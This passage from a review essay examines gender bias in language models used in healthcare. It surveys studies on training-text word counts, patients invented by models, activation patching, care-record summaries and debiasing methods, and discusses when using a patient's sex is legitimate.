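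Only three of the eight template topics (heart disease, diabetes and hypertension) have counterparts among the 57 tasks. That is too few to show whether a higher fill-in-the-blank score goes with a larger gap.

The team then tried to remove gender information from the model with adversarial debiasing. During pretraining, a second network predicts the patient's gender from the embeddings, and the training program adjusts the main model to make those predictions fail. Afterwards, the number of tasks with a significant gap in true-positive rates fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a gap in false alarms stayed at 20. A new classifier could still extract gender information from the embeddings, as researchers have found with other debiasing methods.

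### Text, models and real disease rates

A few studies compare text, models and the population directly. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, searched for mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, a public dataset modelled on the training text of the first LLaMA model. They counted female and male words within 50 words on either side of each mention. About 43% of the mentions had a gendered word nearby, ranging from 4% in GitHub code to 64% in books. Of the gendered words, 56% were male.

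Many of those words probably don't refer to patients. For example, Hansen and colleagues note that a sentence about a man who discovered ovarian cancer would count as a male mention of the disease. Relative to their share of real patients, women were under-represented near mentions of rheumatoid arthritis and over-represented near mentions of HIV/AIDS.

The paper compares GPT-4 with the web text by race but not by gender. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites a gender figure from earlier work by Zack and colleagues. When researchers asked GPT-4 to invent patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 97% were women, compared with about 66% of real patients. GPT-4 therefore overrepresents women with this disease, whereas the web text underrepresents them. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training text, so RedPajama is only a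 substitute for it.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, avoided that problem by including Pythia and Mamba, two series of models trained only on the Pile. They counted words for women and men near 89 diseases in the Pile, using windows of up to 250 tokens. To measure the models, they wrote sentences stating that patients with a given disease are usually women, or usually men, then compared the scores the models gave them and averaged the results over ten wordings. For 15 of the diseases, they also had rates from a US health survey.

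Men ranked first in the Pile for 59 of the 89 diseases. The rankings of larger Pythia and Mamba models matched the Pile's less closely. The models' gender rankings showed no correlation with real disease rates and matched the Pile's rankings somewhat better.

The next table uses Chen and colleagues' figures for seven of the 15 diseases. The middle column shows the percentage of patients who would be women in a population with equal numbers of women and men.

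| Disease | Women among patients | Female words in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 69% | 47% |
| Asthma | 64% | 49% |
| Mental illness | 60% | 47% |
| Hypertension | 49% | 50% |
| COVID-19 | 49% | 37% |
| Coronary artery disease | 36% | 45% |
| Heart attack | 34% | 44% |

Except for COVID-19, the percentages in the Pile are all close to 50%, even for diseases that are much more common in one sex. The wide windows probably blur the differences between diseases. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.33 across all 15 diseases, which isn't statistically significant with so few diseases.

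The largest Llama 3 model then available, with 70 billion parameters, ranked women first for all 15 diseases. In the survey, nine of the 15 are more common in men, so the model's ranking matched the survey for only six. The ranking from the Pile matched for 11, but always ranking men first would have matched for nine.

Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested had good knowledge of real disease rates. Their method can't establish this for gender, because they compared scores without correcting for a model's general preference for one word over another, a correction the fill-in-the-blank score makes. Llama 3 might strongly prefer "women" in these templates and still correctly associate women less with heart attacks than with asthma. The results by language support this explanation, because the Llama and Mistral models preferred women in Chinese and men in French, and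 medical knowledge should not reverse when the language changes.

In English, all the tuned versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters favoured women more than the original did. Later training also moved the OLMo models in that direction.

### Patients invented by models

Stories about invented patients avoid the template problem, but they tend to exaggerate real sex differences. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, had seven open models each write 1,000 patient records for each of 20 diseases, 140,000 in total. Women made up 97.3% of the multiple sclerosis patients invented by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 75.8% of real patients. With OLMo 7B Instruct, Ahsan and colleagues found that women made up 94% of invented multiple sclerosis patients and 98% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease in which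 about 64% of real patients are women.

General text makes diseases look less gendered than they are, while these models make them look more gendered. A model that has learned that most patients with multiple sclerosis are women may describe a woman every time. That would suit a textbook illustration, but a set of records written this way to train a diagnostic program would contain almost no men with the disease. Huang and colleagues report that, among models of up to 34 billion parameters, larger ones wrote more complete records but had more gender bias.

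The results for hypertension differ most, although the disease has almost no gender gap in the US survey:

| Source | Result for hypertension | Study |
|---|---|---|
| US survey | 49% women | Chen and colleagues |
| The Pile | 50% female words | Chen and colleagues |
| Intensive-care patients | 44% women | Zhang and colleagues |
| BERT trained on their notes | Leans male | Zhang and colleagues |
| Patients invented by Llama 2 | 96% men | Huang and colleagues |
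| Llama 3's sentence scores | Women ranked first | Chen and colleagues |
| Patients invented by OLMo | Too many women | Ahsan and colleagues |

The Pile's gender split comes closest to the survey, but it is near 50% for most diseases, so it would match the survey on any disease without a gender gap. The models differ even in the direction of their bias. Someone who tested only Llama 2 might add more text about women to the training data to correct it, and the same change could make OLMo worse.

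### Experiments that change the patient's gender

Ahsan and colleagues looked for the place where OLMo 7B Instruct stores a patient's gender, using a method called activation patching:

1. Give the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and save the numbers that one of its middle layers computes for the last word.
2. Ask the model to describe a patient with a disease such as multiple sclerosis.
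3. While the model processes the end of the disease's name, replace the numbers in the same layer with the saved ones, multiplied by 2.
4. Check whether the gender of the invented patient changes.

Every patient with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis became male, and the text remained fluent. The replacement had little effect without the multiplication. The numbers for "prostate", taken from a request about prostate cancer, were just as effective when multiplied. With a larger multiplier, they also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nursing. The model therefore represents gender in a similar way whether the text states it or only implies it, which helps explain why deleting "she" and "he" is not enough.

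The team then tested whether this information affects a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with neutral ones, and inserted the numbers for "Female" or "Male" into the model. The model rated the same patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with the "Female" numbers than with the "Male" ones. Stating the gender in the prompt produced a similar difference of 3.6 points. This is direct evidence that a gender association inside a model can change its predictions, which a correlation between a bias score and a classifier gap does not provide.

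The training text and the model's design both influence such effects. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, trained nine small models, one for each combination of three designs and three corpora. Each corpus had 89 billion tokens. One contained medical text and the other two general text, mostly from the web. The team gave the models female, male and neutral versions of exam cases about patients in pain and recorded how probable each drug was as the prescription. Their score is the number of drugs that became significantly more probable when the prompt stated a gender, minus the number that became less probable.

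Most models made pain drugs more probable for both women and men than for patients of unstated gender. But the GPT-2 model trained on medical text made opioids less probable for women, while the two models of other designs trained on the same text did not. Word counts from the medical corpus could not have predicted both results. Some of the differences could come from random variation between training runs, since there was only one model for each combination of design and training text.

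A general bias test found no significant gender differences in the models trained on medical text, although the same models treated gender as relevant to prescriptions. The test measured whether the models continued sentences about women and men in a more positive or negative tone than Wikipedia does. Maslenkova and colleagues argue that developers should test a medical model for bias on the task it will perform. Their prescription score compares each gender with neutral patients, so it does not directly show whether women would get less pain relief than men.

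### Summaries of care records

Care services already use language models to summarize records. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made female and male versions of 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London local authority. The study left out records that would make no sense with the gender swapped, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarized both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

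Llama 3, in its version with 8 billion parameters, showed no significant gender differences in tone, topics or individual words. Google's Gemma did:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

Gemma left out details about women. It wrote that a man had delirium, a chest infection and COVID-19, but described the same illnesses in a woman as health complications. It also often described women as managing well despite their problems. Invented diagnoses don't explain the difference, because Rickman checked for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added one that was missing from the record.

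Like Markowitz's study, this one counts words in notes about women and men, but here the patients were identical except for gender, so gender must have caused the differences. Llama 3 may have had an advantage, because the study also used it to correct the records and swap the gender in them, and it might summarize its own wording more evenly. Rickman argues that a care manager who reads a milder account of a woman's needs may give her less help, but the study did not test this.

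The ready-made models in these 2025 studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the models Maslenkova and colleagues trained are very small. Newer systems could behave differently. Even models released in the same year can differ, as Llama 3 and Gemma did.

### Whether to remove gender

Hansen and colleagues argue against removing every demographic reference to reduce bias in medical models, because links between diseases and groups can help doctors treat individuals. Sex affects how likely a disease is, which symptoms it causes and how the body handles drugs. In 2013, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, who clear it from the body more slowly. A program that suggests doses without taking the patient's sex into account could suggest too high a dose for women.

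Hiding sex can also lead to missed diagnoses. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men come to a clinic with a rash and joint pain, and 27 of the women and 3 of the men have lupus. (The numbers are invented, but about nine in ten people with lupus are women.) A program recommends a blood test whenever the risk is at least 2%:

| | Estimated risk | Tested | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program knows the patient's sex | 2.7% for women, 0.3% for men | All the women | 27 of 30 |
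| Program does not know | 1.5% for everyone | Nobody | 0 of 30 |

Giving the program the patient's sex prevents missed diagnoses in the women, but the program still misses all three men. Hansen and colleagues also warn of this danger. Associating lupus with women is accurate, but it is harmful if a model learns that only women have it.

In other cases, a program that uses the patient's gender can pass on unequal care. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have equally severe pain. In the past, doctors gave a strong painkiller to 50% of women and 70% of men with pain this severe. A program trained on their decisions recommends the drug if it estimates at least a 55% chance that a doctor would have given it. If the program is given each patient's gender, it recommends the drug for all the men and none of the women, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. If it isn't, it estimates a 60% chance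 for everyone and recommends the drug for all 200 patients.

Sex helps the lupus program predict the disease because it gives real information about who has it. In the painkiller program, which predicts what doctors did, gender only indicates which patients they treated less. Sex is therefore a legitimate signal when it helps predict something about the patient's body that researchers can measure independently of past care.

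Many cases are harder to classify, because a recorded diagnosis is partly a doctor's decision. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the 3.5 points that OLMo added for female patients might be reasonable. But Sogancioglu and colleagues describe research suggesting that similar problems may lead to a diagnosis of depression in women and of substance abuse in men. If so, part of the difference in depression rates comes from how doctors diagnose patients, and a model that uses gender would repeat their mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to give women and men the same assessment, such as a standard interview, and compare the results with the model's predictions.

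Zhang and colleagues also object to removing gender during pretraining because a classifier built on embeddings with no trace of gender would tend towards demographic parity, which is a poor target for many diseases. Removing gender at this stage also applies the same choice to every later use of the model. A hospital could instead decide separately for each task. It might let a program use sex to estimate the risk of lupus but check that a summary of a patient's needs stays the same when the patient's gender is changed.

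### Learning from the trend in clinical trials

Older clinical trials often included few women, so a model trained on reports of those trials learns more about how diseases and treatments affect men than women. The balance has improved over time, and Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) used that trend in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias in Biomedical Applications*.

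TeDi-BERT trains BERT on summaries of clinical trials while a second network learns to distinguish old summaries from new ones by their embeddings. The training program adjusts BERT to make this harder. Adversarial debiasing uses the same design, but there the second network predicts the patient's gender instead of the age of the text. The aim is for BERT to represent older trials more like recent ones, which included more women, without losing the information that a patient is female.

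The team tested the model on two tasks, predicting whether patients would return to intensive care and how long they would stay in hospital. They scored the predictions of returns by the probability that the model ranks a patient who returned above one who did not. This probability rose from 0.62 to 0.64 for women and from 0.64 to 0.66 for men. Predictions of length of stay also improved slightly for both.

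The method therefore improved predictions for women without making them worse for men, but it left the gap of 0.02 in the first task unchanged. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the better representation of women. New trials differ from old ones in many other ways, including the drugs they test and the terms they use, so making old text more like new text could improve predictions for patients of either sex. Training on trials from the same years but with different proportions of women would separate the two explanations.
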